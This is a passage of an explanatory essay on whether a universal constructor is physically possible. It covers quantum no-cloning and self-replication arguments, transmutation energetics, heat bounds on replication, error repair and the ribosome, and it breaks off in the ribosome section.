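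In *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, Janzing and Wocjan (2017) examined how many cells someone must prepare in advance for a machine to repeat an operation. They counted a machine as working in a cycle only if the number of prepared cells per operation shrinks towards zero as the number of operations grows. In Schaeffer's automaton it does not, because *n* operations require a number of prepared cells proportional to *n*. Whether every physically universal automaton has this limitation is still an open question.

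Their standard is stricter than constructor theory's, which allows a machine to use up a fresh battery on every run as long as the battery counts as a substrate. A steadily growing need for resources therefore does not rule out a constructor. The reason behind the result is a more serious problem. If the surroundings can change anything in a region, they can also change a machine there, so no part of the world can keep its information completely safe. Janzing and Wocjan describe this as a trade-off between control and stability. A universal constructor would need plenty of both, and would need constant repair to stay stable.

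### What a disproof might look like

A universal constructor only has to perform the tasks that other possible programmable constructors can perform. To prove it impossible, someone would have to show that every possible programmable constructor is unable to perform some task that another one can, as in the world of M1, M2 and M3. One way would be to find two possible machines and show that no single machine could perform all the tasks of both.

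Janzing's 2018 paper gives a very short proof of a related result, that no one can control individual cells of an automaton by specifying only the large-scale state of the surroundings. Specifying that state means dividing the surroundings into regions, like blocks of different materials, and stating roughly what proportion of the cells in each region is in each state.

Suppose a recipe of this kind flips the left of two neighbouring cells and leaves the right one alone. In a region 1,000 cells long, shifting the surroundings one cell to the right replaces one cell, so the proportions change by at most 0.1%. If the recipe tolerates errors of that size, the shifted surroundings still satisfy it and should leave the right-hand cell alone. But the laws are the same everywhere on the grid, so shifting the surroundings also shifts their effect, and they flip the right-hand cell. This is a contradiction,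 so no recipe that tolerates such errors can flip only the left cell.

The theorem depends on what Janzing means by "macroscopic", though he expects it to hold under other reasonable definitions. People already move single atoms with equipment they operate by hand, so the theorem does not rule out large machines controlling small things. Janzing concludes that a workable idea of universal control should concern positions relative to the controller, but says it is not obvious how to formulate one. Von Neumann's builder in the reservoir worked in roughly this way, finding its parts by touch.

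## Does quantum theory forbid such a machine?

Two arguments from quantum theory would rule out a universal constructor. One concludes that almost nothing can reproduce itself, and the other that no universal machine can. Both are relevant because a universal constructor can make anything that machines can make, so if machines could build one, it could build another.

### Wigner's count of equations

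In a 1961 essay, the physicist Eugene Wigner treated reproduction as a collision between an organism and its food. Ghirardi (2013), in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*, sets out the details. The organism starts in a state *v* and the food in a state *w*. The collision leaves two organisms in state *v* and some leftovers in a state *r*:

```
v, w   →   v, v, r
```

Quantum theory describes a state by a list of numbers. Let the organism's list have *N* entries and the leftovers' list have *R*. The food has to supply both the second organism and the leftovers, so its list has *NR* entries. The list for everything together has *N*²*R* entries, and the collision must produce the right value for each one, which gives *N*²*R* equations. The only unknowns are the *N* + *R* + *NR* entries for *v*, *r* and *w*.

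If *N* and *R* are both 1,000, there are a billion equations and about a million unknowns. For a real organism, *N* would be vastly larger and the mismatch greater. A system with so many more equations than unknowns usually has no solution, and Wigner wrote that "it would be a miracle" if this one did.

The word "usually" depends on Wigner's assumption that the interaction is random. Quantum theory describes an interaction with a large table of numbers that converts starting states into final ones. Wigner treated this table as random because, as Pati explains in *Replication and Evolution of Quantum Species*, nobody could know much about the interaction inside such a complex organism. Wigner thought living things might need extra laws of physics, which he called "biotonic". But he was not sure of the argument, and *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) quotes him calling it "not truly conclusive".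 Ghirardi suggests that the argument appealed to Wigner because he believed at the time that consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement, so he already expected quantum theory to fall short for conscious organisms.

### Real interactions are not random

Chemistry contradicts Wigner's assumption. Fong (1966), in *Does Quantum Mechanics Exclude Life?*, pointed to DNA, in which each of the two strands is a template for the other. Suppose strand A has only a minute chance of producing another A directly. It might still do so through some intermediate molecule B, and the total chance is a sum over every possible B:

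```
chance(A → A)  =  sum over all B of   chance(A → B) × chance(B → A)
```

Both factors are tiny for a random B but close to 1 for the strand that fits A, so that strand's term alone makes the total large. Fong compared the process to reproducing a photograph by first making a negative. He added that the copies need not be exact, since many changes to a gene leave its protein working.

Another critic, Mario Ageno, gave the example of neutrons, which multiply when they split heavy nuclei. Wigner answered Ageno together with Peter Landsberg, who had reached a conclusion like Wigner's from weaker assumptions. In *Reply to Professor Ageno's Letter*, first published in 1965, they hoped later work would add other features of living matter and make the argument more specific. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen objected that Wigner's random interaction left out one such feature, molecules that carry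 instructions.

An interaction can be extremely rare among random ones and still be simple to carry out. For example, a rule that copies one ten-bit memory into another that holds only 0s has to work for all 1,024 patterns the first memory can hold. A reversible rule picked at random would do this with a probability below one in 10^6,000, but ten simple operations, one per bit, do it every time.

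Marletto (2015), in *Constructor theory of life*, gives the general form of this reply. She points out that Wigner's reasoning would rule out every specialised kind of construction, not only reproduction. An interaction can be extremely rare among all conceivable ones and still consist of simple steps, carried out in an order set by instructions. The laws of physics then do not need to contain the design, because the instructions do.

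In 1989, John Baez published a reply to Wigner that is better known than Marletto's. Wigner had fixed in advance which part of the system was the organism and which was the food. Baez proved that if the division is chosen afterwards, almost every interaction copies some single state, given the right starting conditions. Marletto does not rely on this proof, and objects that a defender of Wigner could call those starting conditions just as improbable.

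### Overlap and the no-cloning theorem

Wigner had come close to the no-cloning theorem, a much firmer result. In a 1998 note in *Notes on a Paulian Idea*, the physicist Christopher Fuchs observes that Wigner had written down the equation for copying a quantum state and had remarked that many different states must all represent a living organism. Wigner did not ask whether one interaction could copy them all. According to Pati, he even assumed that any quantum combination of living states could also reproduce, which the no-cloning theorem shows is wrong.

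The theorem depends on the overlap between two quantum states, which measures how hard they are to tell apart. The square of the overlap is the chance that a system in one state passes a test for the other. A vertically polarised photon always passes through a vertical filter, and identical states have an overlap of 1. A horizontally polarised photon never passes through that filter, so the overlap between horizontal and vertical is 0. A diagonally polarised photon passes half the time, so the overlap between diagonal and vertical is about 0.71. Strictly, an overlap is a complex number, but only its size matters here.

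Two rules are enough for the proof. The overlap of combined systems is the product of the separate overlaps, and the evolution of an isolated system leaves overlaps unchanged.

Suppose a machine could copy either of two states with overlap *a*. The machine and its blank material start out the same in both cases, so they do not affect the overlap at the start. Let *r* be the overlap of everything apart from the two copies at the end:

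```
before    a
after     a × a × r
so        a = a²r
```

Either *a* is 0, or *ar* is 1. Since no overlap exceeds 1, *ar* can be 1 only if *a* is 1, which means the two states are the same. A machine can therefore copy two different states only if their overlap is 0. Copying vertical and diagonal photons would reduce their overlap from 0.71 to 0.5 or less, making them easier to tell apart.

William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published the no-cloning theorem in 1982, and Dennis Dieks published it independently the same year. Ghirardi had already derived it while refereeing a paper by Nick Herbert, who proposed to send signals faster than light by copying photons. The other referee, Asher Peres, knew the paper was wrong but recommended publishing it because he expected the search for the error to be useful.

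The theorem allows ordinary information to be copied. In constructor theory's terms, Marletto and colleagues write, copying a set of quantum states is a possible task exactly when every pair in the set has zero overlap. The 0s and 1s in a computer's memory meet this condition for all practical purposes.

### A constructor with full instructions

A cloning machine has to copy a state without being told what it is. A constructor has an advantage because its program can describe the state completely. In *Quantum mechanical Universal constructor*, Pati and Braunstein (2003) asked whether a machine with such programs could reproduce every quantum system.

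Their machine follows von Neumann's description-copying scheme. It starts with the state to be reproduced, a program for that state, a control unit and a stock of identical blank systems, which play the part of food. It uses some of the blanks to make a second copy of both the state and the program, and the control unit then separates parent from offspring:

```
before    state, program, control unit, blanks
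after     state, state, program, program, altered control unit, fewer blanks
```

Now compare two runs of the same machine, for two different states with their own programs. Let *a* be the overlap of the two states, *p* the overlap of the two programs and *c* the overlap of the two control units afterwards. The control units and blanks start out the same in both runs, so at the start they each contribute a factor of 1. The rules for overlaps then give:

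```
before    a × p
after     a × a × p × p × c
so        ap = a²p²c
```

Moving everything to one side gives *ap*(1 − *apc*) = 0, the form that Chakrabarty and Prashant use in *Non Existence of Quantum Mechanical Self Replicating Machine*. So *a* = 0, *p* = 0 or *apc* = 1. The last case requires all three overlaps to be 1, which means the two runs were identical. For two different states, *a* or *p* must therefore be 0.

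If *a* = 0, as it is for von Neumann's machines, a test can always distinguish the two states, and the theorem places no condition on their programs. If the states overlap, as those of vertical and diagonal photons do, their programs must be perfectly distinguishable.

No finite memory can meet this requirement if the machine has to handle every state. Even a single qubit has infinitely many states (a photon's polarisation, for example, can point at any angle), and nearly all pairs of them overlap. Each state therefore needs a program that is perfectly distinguishable from nearly all the others, but a memory of *n* qubits can hold only 2^*n* perfectly distinguishable programs.

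The supply of blank qubits also runs out, because every offspring needs its own copy of the program. With a 15-qubit program for a one-qubit state, each generation uses 16 blank qubits, so a stock of 1,600 lasts for 100 generations. As the program grows without limit, the number of generations falls to zero. Pati and Braunstein conclude that no machine with finite resources can reliably reproduce arbitrary quantum states.

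They note that they could allow the machine to fail sometimes and signal when it does. If the states and the programs both overlap, the average failure rate for two jobs is at least *ap*/(1 + *ap*). With *a* = 0.71 and *p* = 0.5, this is about 26%.

### How the result differs from no-cloning

The algebra is the same as in the no-cloning theorem, with *ap* in place of *a*, because the machine copies the state and its program together. The no-cloning theorem limits the copying of an unknown state, but someone who knows the state can prepare as many copies as they like. Pati and Braunstein's limit, however, holds even when the program fully describes the state, because a finite memory cannot hold a separate program for each of infinitely many states.

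A classical machine with a finite tape cannot set a pointer to every possible angle either, so part of this problem does not come from quantum theory. In idealised classical physics, the machine could avoid the problem by using a second pointer as its program and copying that pointer's angle exactly. Quantum theory rules this out because two slightly different settings can overlap, and the machine cannot copy overlapping programs.

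The same requirement applies to a machine that does not reproduce itself. Suppose it only builds the state from a blank and keeps its program intact for the next run. The overlap is then *p* before the run and *pac* after it, so different states still need programs with zero overlap.

A different theory of motion might not allow such a machine either. Chakrabarty, Prashant and Choudhury (2007), in *Self Replication and Signalling*, argue that exact reproduction of arbitrary quantum states would let two people who share entangled particles communicate faster than light. Any theory that forbids such signals but keeps the rest of their set-up would therefore also rule out such reproduction.

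### What a finite program can achieve

The theorem requires exact reproduction. If small errors are acceptable, a finite number of programs is enough for one qubit. Pati and Braunstein give no figures for this, but the number is easy to estimate roughly. Physicists picture the states of a qubit as points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. If we choose enough points that every state lies within a distance *ε* of one of them, and write a program for each, then each program covers a patch with an area of about π*ε*². The whole sphere has an area of 4π, so about 4/*ε*² programs are needed.

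| Largest error, *ε* | Distinguishable programs | Program length | Chance of failing a test for the exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | about 9 bits | at most 1 in 400 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | about 15 bits | at most 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 4 million | about 22 bits | at most 1 in 4 million |

Round patches have to overlap to cover a sphere completely, which adds less than one bit to each length.

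No finite set of programs works for every *ε*, but a finite set is enough for any particular *ε*, and constructor theory requires only that for a task to be possible. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that Deutsch's definition does not require. Pati and Braunstein come close to this view themselves, writing that if one allows for errors, "an approximate universal constructor should exist".

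Larger systems need far longer programs. With *ε* = 0.01, the same estimate gives about 16,000 bits for an arbitrary state of ten qubits, and the length roughly doubles with each further qubit. At 300 qubits it reaches about 10^91 bits. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down the programs for most 300-qubit states.

This is a severe practical limit, but it applies to every programmable machine, and a universal constructor only has to match what the others can do. It also matters little for ordinary products, because an enormous number of quantum states all count as a steel door, for example, and the maker does not have to choose among them.

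### Why organisms escape the theorem

Pati and Braunstein also conclude that a "quantum mechanical living organism cannot self-replicate" and that quantum theory in its present form cannot model a living system. These conclusions do not follow from their theorem.

DNA falls under the harmless case, *a* = 0. Two different sequences of its four chemical letters are different molecules, which a suitable test can tell apart. For a similar reason, Pati and Braunstein accept that classical physics can explain how DNA replicates. Pati expects most readers to prefer the explanation that organisms operate in a classical regime, where constant disturbance from their surroundings destroys quantum combinations. He notes that the bacterium *E. coli* makes a copying error only about once in a thousand generations.

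Marletto adds two objections. Organisms do not need to be universal constructors, since they make very few of the possible products. They also don't copy an exact quantum state. A bacterium passes on the property of being that kind of bacterium, which a vast number of states share, and no daughter cell matches its parent atom for atom. If daughter cells had to match exactly, there would be no variation and so no evolution.

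Pati and Braunstein speculate that quantum limits on copying might cause mutations at just the rate that evolution needs. But their theorem sets no minimum error for perfectly distinguishable states, so it gives no reason to expect any particular mutation rate.

### Laws of physics that contain no designs

These replies leave unanswered Wigner's underlying worry that reproduction is too accurate to be possible under laws of physics that were not made for it. Marletto made the worry precise by asking whether accurate self-reproduction is possible under no-design laws, which are laws that do not already contain the designs of organisms.

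Her definition starts with generic resources, which are things that exist in effectively unlimited numbers. On the early Earth they included light, water, simple catalysts and small organic molecules. No-design laws meet two conditions:

- Generic resources can perform only a few simple tasks, and only to a limited accuracy.
- Generic resources acting only on each other can never produce a good constructor for any more complicated task.

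Marletto's examples suggest that the second condition concerns only direct production, though read literally it would seem to rule out the origin of life. Laws would fail the test if they let bacteria form straight from simple molecules, or if they allowed only beneficial mutations. Long evolution from crude beginnings does not count as direct production.

She answers that accurate self-reproduction is possible under no-design laws if they allow information media, the systems whose states can be copied and permuted, and if there is enough time, energy and generic resources. Quantum theory allows information media, since two qubit states with zero overlap are enough to make one.

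### Why accurate self-reproduction needs a copied recipe

Marletto's argument covers any accurate constructor for a complicated task, and her main example is a factory that makes cars from raw materials. No law of nature makes cars, so the factory must follow a recipe of simpler steps. If every step were specific to that car, each would need the same explanation as the car. The machinery must therefore be general enough to follow other recipes, which makes it a programmable constructor. The same reasoning applies to the machinery's own parts, down to steps that the recipe can leave out because they happen without help, such as aluminium oxidising in air.

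The factory also wears out, so it has to renew both its machinery and its recipe before they fail. It can rebuild the machinery by following the recipe. But if it needed a second recipe to rebuild the first, it would need a third to rebuild the second, and so on. No-design laws cannot supply the recipe either. So the factory has to copy the existing recipe piece by piece, without interpreting it.

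Some copies will contain mistakes, and correcting them requires discrete symbols. Suppose a dial set to 3 drifts to 3.02. If every setting is allowed, nothing marks 3.02 as an error, but if only whole numbers are allowed, a machine can move the dial back to 3. Marletto concludes that the recipe must be digital.

When a machine builds a copy of itself, these requirements add up to von Neumann's scheme of a recipe, a copier and a builder. Marletto therefore regards the scheme as necessary under no-design laws if the copying is to be highly accurate and its accuracy is to be improvable.

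She also considers an alternative, a machine that scans a bacterium in three dimensions and prints another. Without a recipe, it could not distinguish a damaged part from a sound one, which would limit its accuracy. Scanning many bacteria and keeping the features they share would help with random damage, but the machine would still need instructions for assembling what it had scanned, and those instructions would need renewing too. The argument is fairly persuasive but not a formal proof, since terms such as "a few tasks" and "good approximation" have no numbers attached.

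Evolution can begin without accurate machines. Marletto points to short strands of RNA, which copy themselves so poorly that their existence requires no design. In a mild environment with plenty of resources, natural selection can start as long as each kind of strand leaves at least one viable copy on average.

Marletto also builds a quantum model of the scheme. The recipe is a row of qubits, each in one of two states with zero overlap, and applying one standard operation to each qubit copies the recipe. Another operation, controlled by the recipe, turns generic resources into new machinery. Recipes for different self-reproducers have zero overlap, so the model satisfies Pati and Braunstein's condition. Marletto assumes the building operation and includes no chemistry, so the model shows that the scheme is consistent with quantum theory but not how to build anything.

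If Marletto is right, a universal constructor would also need a digital recipe for maintaining itself, and would have to copy that recipe before it wore out. Bacteria already do both without being universal. Her result therefore answers the quantum objections to self-reproduction, but does not fill the gap in Deutsch's argument that a universal constructor can exist.

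## Could a universal constructor turn any matter into any object?

Even a perfect universal constructor could not make every object from every kind of matter. Each task it performs is defined for particular inputs, and the matter at hand may lack something the object needs. A machine that makes steel doors from iron ore cannot make them from plywood by chemical means, because plywood contains almost no iron.

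The question is trivial if the machine may use any other materials. Given plywood and iron ore, it can set the plywood aside and make a door from the ore. The plywood is the raw material only if its atoms end up in the door, so the task has to state what else the machine may use. Under the newer definition, a universal constructor has to find the ore itself, but that doesn't make the plywood any more useful.

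### Chemistry rearranges atoms

As with ammonia, the atoms in any chemical reaction must balance. Deutsch adds that the products cannot have more free energy (energy that can do work) than the ingredients, whatever the catalyst. For example, carbon dioxide and water contain all the atoms needed to make glucose, but making a kilogram of glucose from them takes at least 16 million joules from elsewhere, which plants get from sunlight.

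If an element is missing, no amount of chemical energy will supply it. Standard reference figures for the human body show how little it has in common with a silicon chip:

| Element | Share of a human body by mass | Share of a bare chip by mass |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 60–65% | small |
| Carbon | about 20% | trace |
| Hydrogen | about 10% | trace |
| Nitrogen | about 3% | trace |
| Calcium and phosphorus | about 2.5% | trace |
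| Silicon | about 0.001% | nearly all |

A 70-kilogram body contains about a gram of silicon. A chip one centimetre square and three quarters of a millimetre thick weighs a little under 0.2 grams, so the body has enough silicon for about five. Its other elements could not replace the silicon needed for more, though its 14 kilograms of carbon could become diamond, plastic or fuel. The same limit applies to the molecular assemblers that Eric Drexler proposed, because they would build by placing reactive molecules, and chemical reactions do not change one element into another.

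### Carbon and oxygen into silicon

Making one element from another means changing atomic nuclei. Carbon-12 has six protons and six neutrons, and oxygen-16 has eight of each. Together they have fourteen of each, which is exactly what silicon-28 contains. Silicon-28 is slightly lighter than the two nuclei it could come from, and the missing mass comes out as energy:

```
carbon-12          12.0000
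oxygen-16          15.9949
together           27.9949
silicon-28         27.9769
difference          0.0180 atomic mass units  =  16.8 MeV
```

An MeV is a million electronvolts, and a typical chemical bond has an energy of a few electronvolts.

The reaction releases energy overall, but it is hard to start because both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. Experimenters at the TRIUMF laboratory in Vancouver have produced silicon-28 this way. *12C+16O sub-barrier radiative capture cross-section measurements* (2011) describes collisions at 6.6 and 7.2 MeV. The lower energy was 15% below that needed to overcome the repulsion, which puts this energy barrier at about 8 MeV, roughly two million times the energy of a chemical bond. Courtin, Goasduff and colleagues studied the reaction at five energies around the barrier in *Search for 28Si cluster states through the 12C+16O radiative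 capture* (2012).

Nuclei can fuse below the barrier by quantum tunnelling, but the chance falls exponentially as the energy drops. Stars fuse carbon with oxygen at collision energies of 3.0 to 7.2 MeV, according to Fang, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental measurement of 12C + 16O fusion at stellar energies*. Most of these reactions do not leave silicon-28. The newly fused nucleus has so much energy that it usually throws out a particle:

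```
carbon-12 + oxygen-16  →  aluminium-27 + proton       5.2 MeV released
carbon-12 + oxygen-16  →  magnesium-24 + helium-4     6.8 MeV released
carbon-12 + oxygen-16  →  silicon-28 + gamma rays    16.8 MeV released (rare)
```

A constructor could collect the aluminium and protons and fuse them, releasing the remaining 11.6 MeV. It could also collect and fuse the magnesium and helium. Every route from carbon and oxygen to silicon releases the same total energy, but each extra step has its own barrier.

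Existing equipment is very far from converting one element into another in bulk. Fang and colleagues fired oxygen nuclei at graphite with an accelerator that can deliver beams of tens of microamperes. A beam of ten microamperes carries about 60 trillion nuclei per second. Even if every one fused with a carbon nucleus to form silicon, making a gram would take about 11 years. In practice, nearly all the nuclei lose their energy in the graphite without fusing.

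Making one kilogram of silicon from carbon and oxygen releases about 58 trillion joules, roughly the energy of a 14-kiloton nuclear explosion. No known law forbids the conversion, so a universal constructor could presumably carry it out, but it would need energy to start the reaction and somewhere to put the heat.

### Hydrogen into gold

Deutsch uses a more extreme example, the task of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold with no more than an amount *E* of energy. Mass and energy are equivalent, so the task is impossible if

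```
E  <  (M − m) c²
```

where *c* is the speed of light. Turning one kilogram of hydrogen into two kilograms of gold would therefore take at least 90 thousand trillion joules, or about 1,500 times the energy that a kilogram of silicon releases when it forms.

Deutsch thinks no constructor could come close to this limit, and he sketches how a near-optimal one might work. If it has plenty of energy, it uses an accelerator to convert the hydrogen into a slightly smaller mass of gold. It turns the leftover energy into pairs of particles and antiparticles, discards the antiparticles and makes more gold from the particles. If it has little energy, it first fuses some of the hydrogen for power and then makes gold from the fusion products.

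The minimum energy is out of reach because, in every reaction physicists have observed, creating a proton or neutron also creates a matching antiparticle. Half of the new mass is therefore antimatter, which is discarded, so making the extra kilogram of gold takes about twice the minimum energy.

Making gold from hydrogen requires no extra mass if the hydrogen has as many protons as the gold has protons and neutrons combined. A gold nucleus has 79 protons and 118 neutrons, so 197 hydrogen atoms are enough if 118 of their protons turn into neutrons. The gold would weigh about 0.8% less than the hydrogen, and the whole process would release energy. In principle, even hydrogen could become gold, but the amount of gold depends on the hydrogen and energy available.

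### The heat that building releases

Building an ordered object usually gives off heat. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), Jeremy England derived a lower bound on the heat a self-reproducing system must release.

His argument compares a process with its exact reverse. The basic laws of physics allow any sequence of molecular movements to run backwards, but a sequence that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times less likely to run backwards than forwards. Here *kT* is roughly the energy of a molecule's random thermal motion. If a reaction gives off 10*kT* of heat, its reverse is about 22,000 times less likely.

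One bacterium can become two through an enormous number of different sequences. Averaging over all of them gives an inequality:

```
heat/kT + rise in internal entropy  ≥  ln(chance of copying / chance of uncopying)
```

Internal entropy measures the disorder of the bacteria and their food. "Uncopying" is one of two bacteria turning back into the food it was made from, in the time a division normally takes. The harder a copy is to undo, the more heat or disorder making it must produce. This inequality is not specific to living things, so it also applies to the products of a constructor.

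England applied it to *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. As MIT News explains, each cell has about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, and one bond would take about 600 years to break by itself. England assumed that a division reversing itself is even less likely than all of a cell's peptide bonds breaking within 20 minutes. This gave him a minimum heat of tens of billions of *kT* per division. The actual heat is about 350 billion *kT*, at most about six times the minimum. An earlier draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), gave a factor of less than three, so the comparison is sensitive to the estimated chance of reversal.

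These amounts are small by everyday standards. The draft gives the bacterium's dry mass as 0.3 trillionths of a gram, so the actual heat is about 5 million joules per kilogram of dry bacteria. Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about nine times as much.

The physics behind the inequality is sound. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived the same relation from deterministic laws and considered England's analysis serious. The dispute is over how England estimated the chance of uncopying. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, objects that things rarely fall apart by the reverse of the process that made them. A dead bacterium decays by a separate process rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen, and the speed of that decay implies nothing in general about the heat released in building the bacterium.

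One of England's own examples, which compares a self-copying RNA molecule with a hypothetical DNA version, illustrates the problem. He calculated that, because DNA lasts far longer, copying it equally fast would have to release more heat than the reaction could provide. But his durability figures measure how fast water breaks the molecules, which is not the reverse of how they form. Kolchinsky notes that the reverse reaction can remove a unit of RNA in about a minute under some conditions, whereas water takes about four years. England's calculation therefore does not show that the DNA version is impossible.

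Using observed death rates does not make the bound useful. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation. With this rate, England's formula gives a minimum of only 7.6*kT*, less than a cell gets from a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. Kolchinsky also proves that a self-copying molecule cannot both multiply and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per molecule. If a lone molecule reverted easily, it would also form easily from its ingredients without a parent, so it would no longer depend on copying.

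A universal constructor would therefore have to release heat whenever it made something hard to undo, but nobody can yet calculate a tight minimum for a complicated object. The machine could not keep absorbing this heat itself, so its substrates must include somewhere to put it. Deutsch considers a machine that stores ever more energy in a black hole, the most compact store possible. The hole's gravity would become harder to manage as it grew, so the machine would eventually be unable to do the same job in the same way.

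Sorting mixed matter also takes energy, but the minimum is small. At room temperature, picking out one atom from a billion others takes at least 21*kT*, or about half an electronvolt, which is less than the energy of a typical chemical bond. Real sorting takes far more because the machine has to process the other billion atoms too.

### Errors and repair

A machine may have the right atoms and enough energy and still put some of the atoms in the wrong places. Suppose it makes one error in every million steps. A product that takes a billion steps will have about a thousand defects, and the chance of a perfect one is practically zero. Checking helps a great deal:

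```
errors in a billion steps                      1,000
left after a check that finds 99.9% of them        1
left after a second such check                 0.001   (one product in a thousand)
```

The second check is this effective only if it doesn't miss the same defects as the first. The machine must also be able to reach each defect, remove the faulty part and replace it without causing more damage. Checking and repair use spare parts and energy and leave scrap, so the statement of the task should include all three.

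The machine's own parts also fail. If it has a billion parts that each last a thousand years on average, one fails about every 30 seconds, or about a million a year. An annual service would therefore be useless. Checking and repair have to run all the time, as they do in living cells.

Deutsch uses the example of a machine that turns a coin from heads to tails. An ideal machine would recover all the energy it used to move the coin, but a real one loses some as heat, and thermal noise always leaves a small chance that the coin lands wrongly or the machine breaks. He therefore describes real machines with more lenient tasks, which allow stated amounts of lost energy and error. Even a machine that could perform these tasks would wear out, so keeping it working is a further task, with the machine itself as a substrate.

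Repair also needs a lasting recipe, as in Marletto's argument about the car factory. Deutsch's example is the ship of Theseus, whose decaying planks the Athenians replaced one by one. Without a blueprint, the ship would slowly change shape because they would copy each new plank from a worn one.

### A task whose reverse may be impossible

A possible task must be repeatable, so wear can also make a task impossible, and it may do so for a task but not for its reverse. *Emergence of Constructor-based Irreversibility in Quantum Systems* (Marletto, Vedral and colleagues, 2020) studies an example in theory and in a photon experiment by Marco Genovese's team in Turin.

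The machine is a quantum homogeniser, a row of qubits that all start in the same state. Another qubit, the substrate, meets each of them in turn and partly swaps states with it. If the row is long enough, the substrate ends up very close to the state the machine's qubits started in. Violaris and Marletto (2022), in *The irreversibility cost of purifying Szilard's engine*, compare the homogeniser to a refrigerator, which cools whatever someone puts in it and should then be ready to cool something else.

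The team compared two tasks. One turns a definite qubit, which always reads 0, into a random one, and the other turns a random qubit into a definite one. Their random state was slightly imperfect and read 0 in 55% of tests. In one part of the experiment, each partial swap halved the remaining gap between the substrate and its target. The theoretical chances of reading 0 were:

| Task | Start | After 1 swap | After 2 | After 3 | Target |
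|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite to random | 100% | 78% | 66% | 61% | 55% |
| Random to definite | 55% | 78% | 89% | 94% | 100% |

The measurements agreed well with these values. After three swaps, the remaining gap is about six percentage points in both directions, but the error is easier to detect in one direction than in the other. If a qubit should always read 0, a single 1 is enough to detect the fault, which would take about 18 tests on average. It takes several hundred tests to notice that a random qubit reads 0 in 61% of them instead of 55%. Physicists measure how close two quantum states are by their fidelity, which is 1 for identical states. By that measure, the error is about 0.3% for the definite-to-random task and 5.6% for its reverse.

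The machine must also survive being used. The researchers define its relative deterioration as

```
relative deterioration  =  error in the task / steadiness of the machine
```

where steadiness is the fidelity between the machine's state after a number of uses and its original state. If relative deterioration shrinks to zero as the machine grows and the number of uses rises, the machine approaches a perfect constructor. If it grows without limit, the machine does not.

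Making definite qubits degrades the machine more than making random ones. A fully random qubit reads 1 half the time, and swaps can move that 1 but cannot remove it. If the substrate ends up reading 0, the 1 must be in the machine, so the chance that the machine still contains only 0s roughly halves with each use, however large the machine is. Random qubits are much less sensitive to swaps. A 1% swap with a random substrate lowers the fidelity of a definite machine qubit by 0.5%, while a 1% swap with a definite substrate lowers that of a random machine qubit by only 0.0025%.

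In the experiment, as the number of machine qubits and uses increased, relative deterioration fell for the definite-to-random task and rose for the reverse task. But the machine had only three qubits, represented by single photons passing through a chain of beam splitters. For each later use, the team prepared new photons to match the state the previous use would have left the machine in, including the correlations they could observe. The claims about very large machines rest on theory and simulation.

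Although the laws are reversible, they allow a machine for one task but perhaps not for its reverse. Running the whole process backwards would restore the original qubits, but Violaris and Marletto explain that this works only on the substrates the machine has already treated, because their states are now correlated with the machine's. A constructor has to work on any qubit in the permitted input state, including one it has not treated before. This asymmetry does not depend on delicate quantum effects, since *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* finds it in a version of the homogeniser without quantum interference between the machine and the substrate, which is closer to ordinary heating and erasing.

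The result does not prove that the reverse task is impossible, and the researchers say only that it "need not be" possible. Another machine might succeed where the homogeniser fails. Their measure of steadiness may also be too strict, since constructor theory requires a machine to keep its ability, not its exact state. A single stray 1 spread thinly over a very large machine would hardly affect the next task.

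The machine can easily make a random qubit definite if its inputs include a new qubit that reads 0. It swaps the two and discards the random one as waste, much as a refrigerator releases heat into the kitchen. The task is difficult only when the machine has to absorb the disorder itself.

### How interchangeable is matter?

A universal constructor could carry out every conversion that physics allows, so matter would be much more interchangeable than it is today. Using chemistry alone, it could turn wood, food or plastic into almost anything made of the same elements. With nuclear reactions, it could change the elements too. Different kinds of matter would still have very different uses. Carbon and oxygen release 58 trillion joules for each kilogram of silicon they form, whereas making a kilogram of silicon from iron-56 takes about 30 trillion joules. A machine whose only source of matter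 and energy was a cold lump of iron could not make the silicon, even though the iron contains enough protons and neutrons.

Universality does not imply that all matter is interchangeable. Even for a machine that could change one element into another, finding and extracting an element would often be easier than making it. Silicon, for example, makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by mass, so extracting it from sand would be far easier than making it from carbon and oxygen.

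The choice of matter also limits the machine more when the task specifies the product more closely. A silicon chip requires silicon, but if the task accepts any working computer, carbon may be enough, since engineers have made transistors from carbon nanotubes. Under the interoperability principle, any medium with enough capacity can hold a given piece of information. Deutsch suggests that work and heat may obey similar principles, but he proposes none for raw materials.

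## How close do cells, factories and proposed molecular assemblers come?

No existing system can make everything that other machines can make, but some come closer than others. Two measures are enough to compare them: repertoire, the range of things a system can make, and closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply for itself. A bacterium has a narrow repertoire but makes all its own parts. A 3D printer can make a wide variety of plastic shapes but not its own motor.

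### The ribosome

The ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, reads a strand of RNA three chemical letters at a time. RNA has four letters, so there are 64 possible triplets. Of these, 61 each stand for one of 20 amino acids, and the other three mark the end of the protein:

```
RNA        AUG          GCU       AAA      UGG          UAA
protein    methionine - alanine - lysine - tryptophan   (stop)
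```

Small carrier molecules bring the amino acids. Each carrier has three letters that pair with a matching triplet on the strand. The ribosome joins the carrier's amino acid to the end of the growing chain, then moves three letters along the strand. At the stop signal, it releases the protein and can start on a different strand.

A ribosome can make an enormous range of products, since a chain of just 100 amino acids can have about 10^130 different sequences, but every product is an unbranched chain of amino acids. It cannot make a fat, a sugar or a strand of RNA. Researchers have altered the carriers so that ribosomes accept more than a hundred other amino acids, but the products are still chains of the same type.

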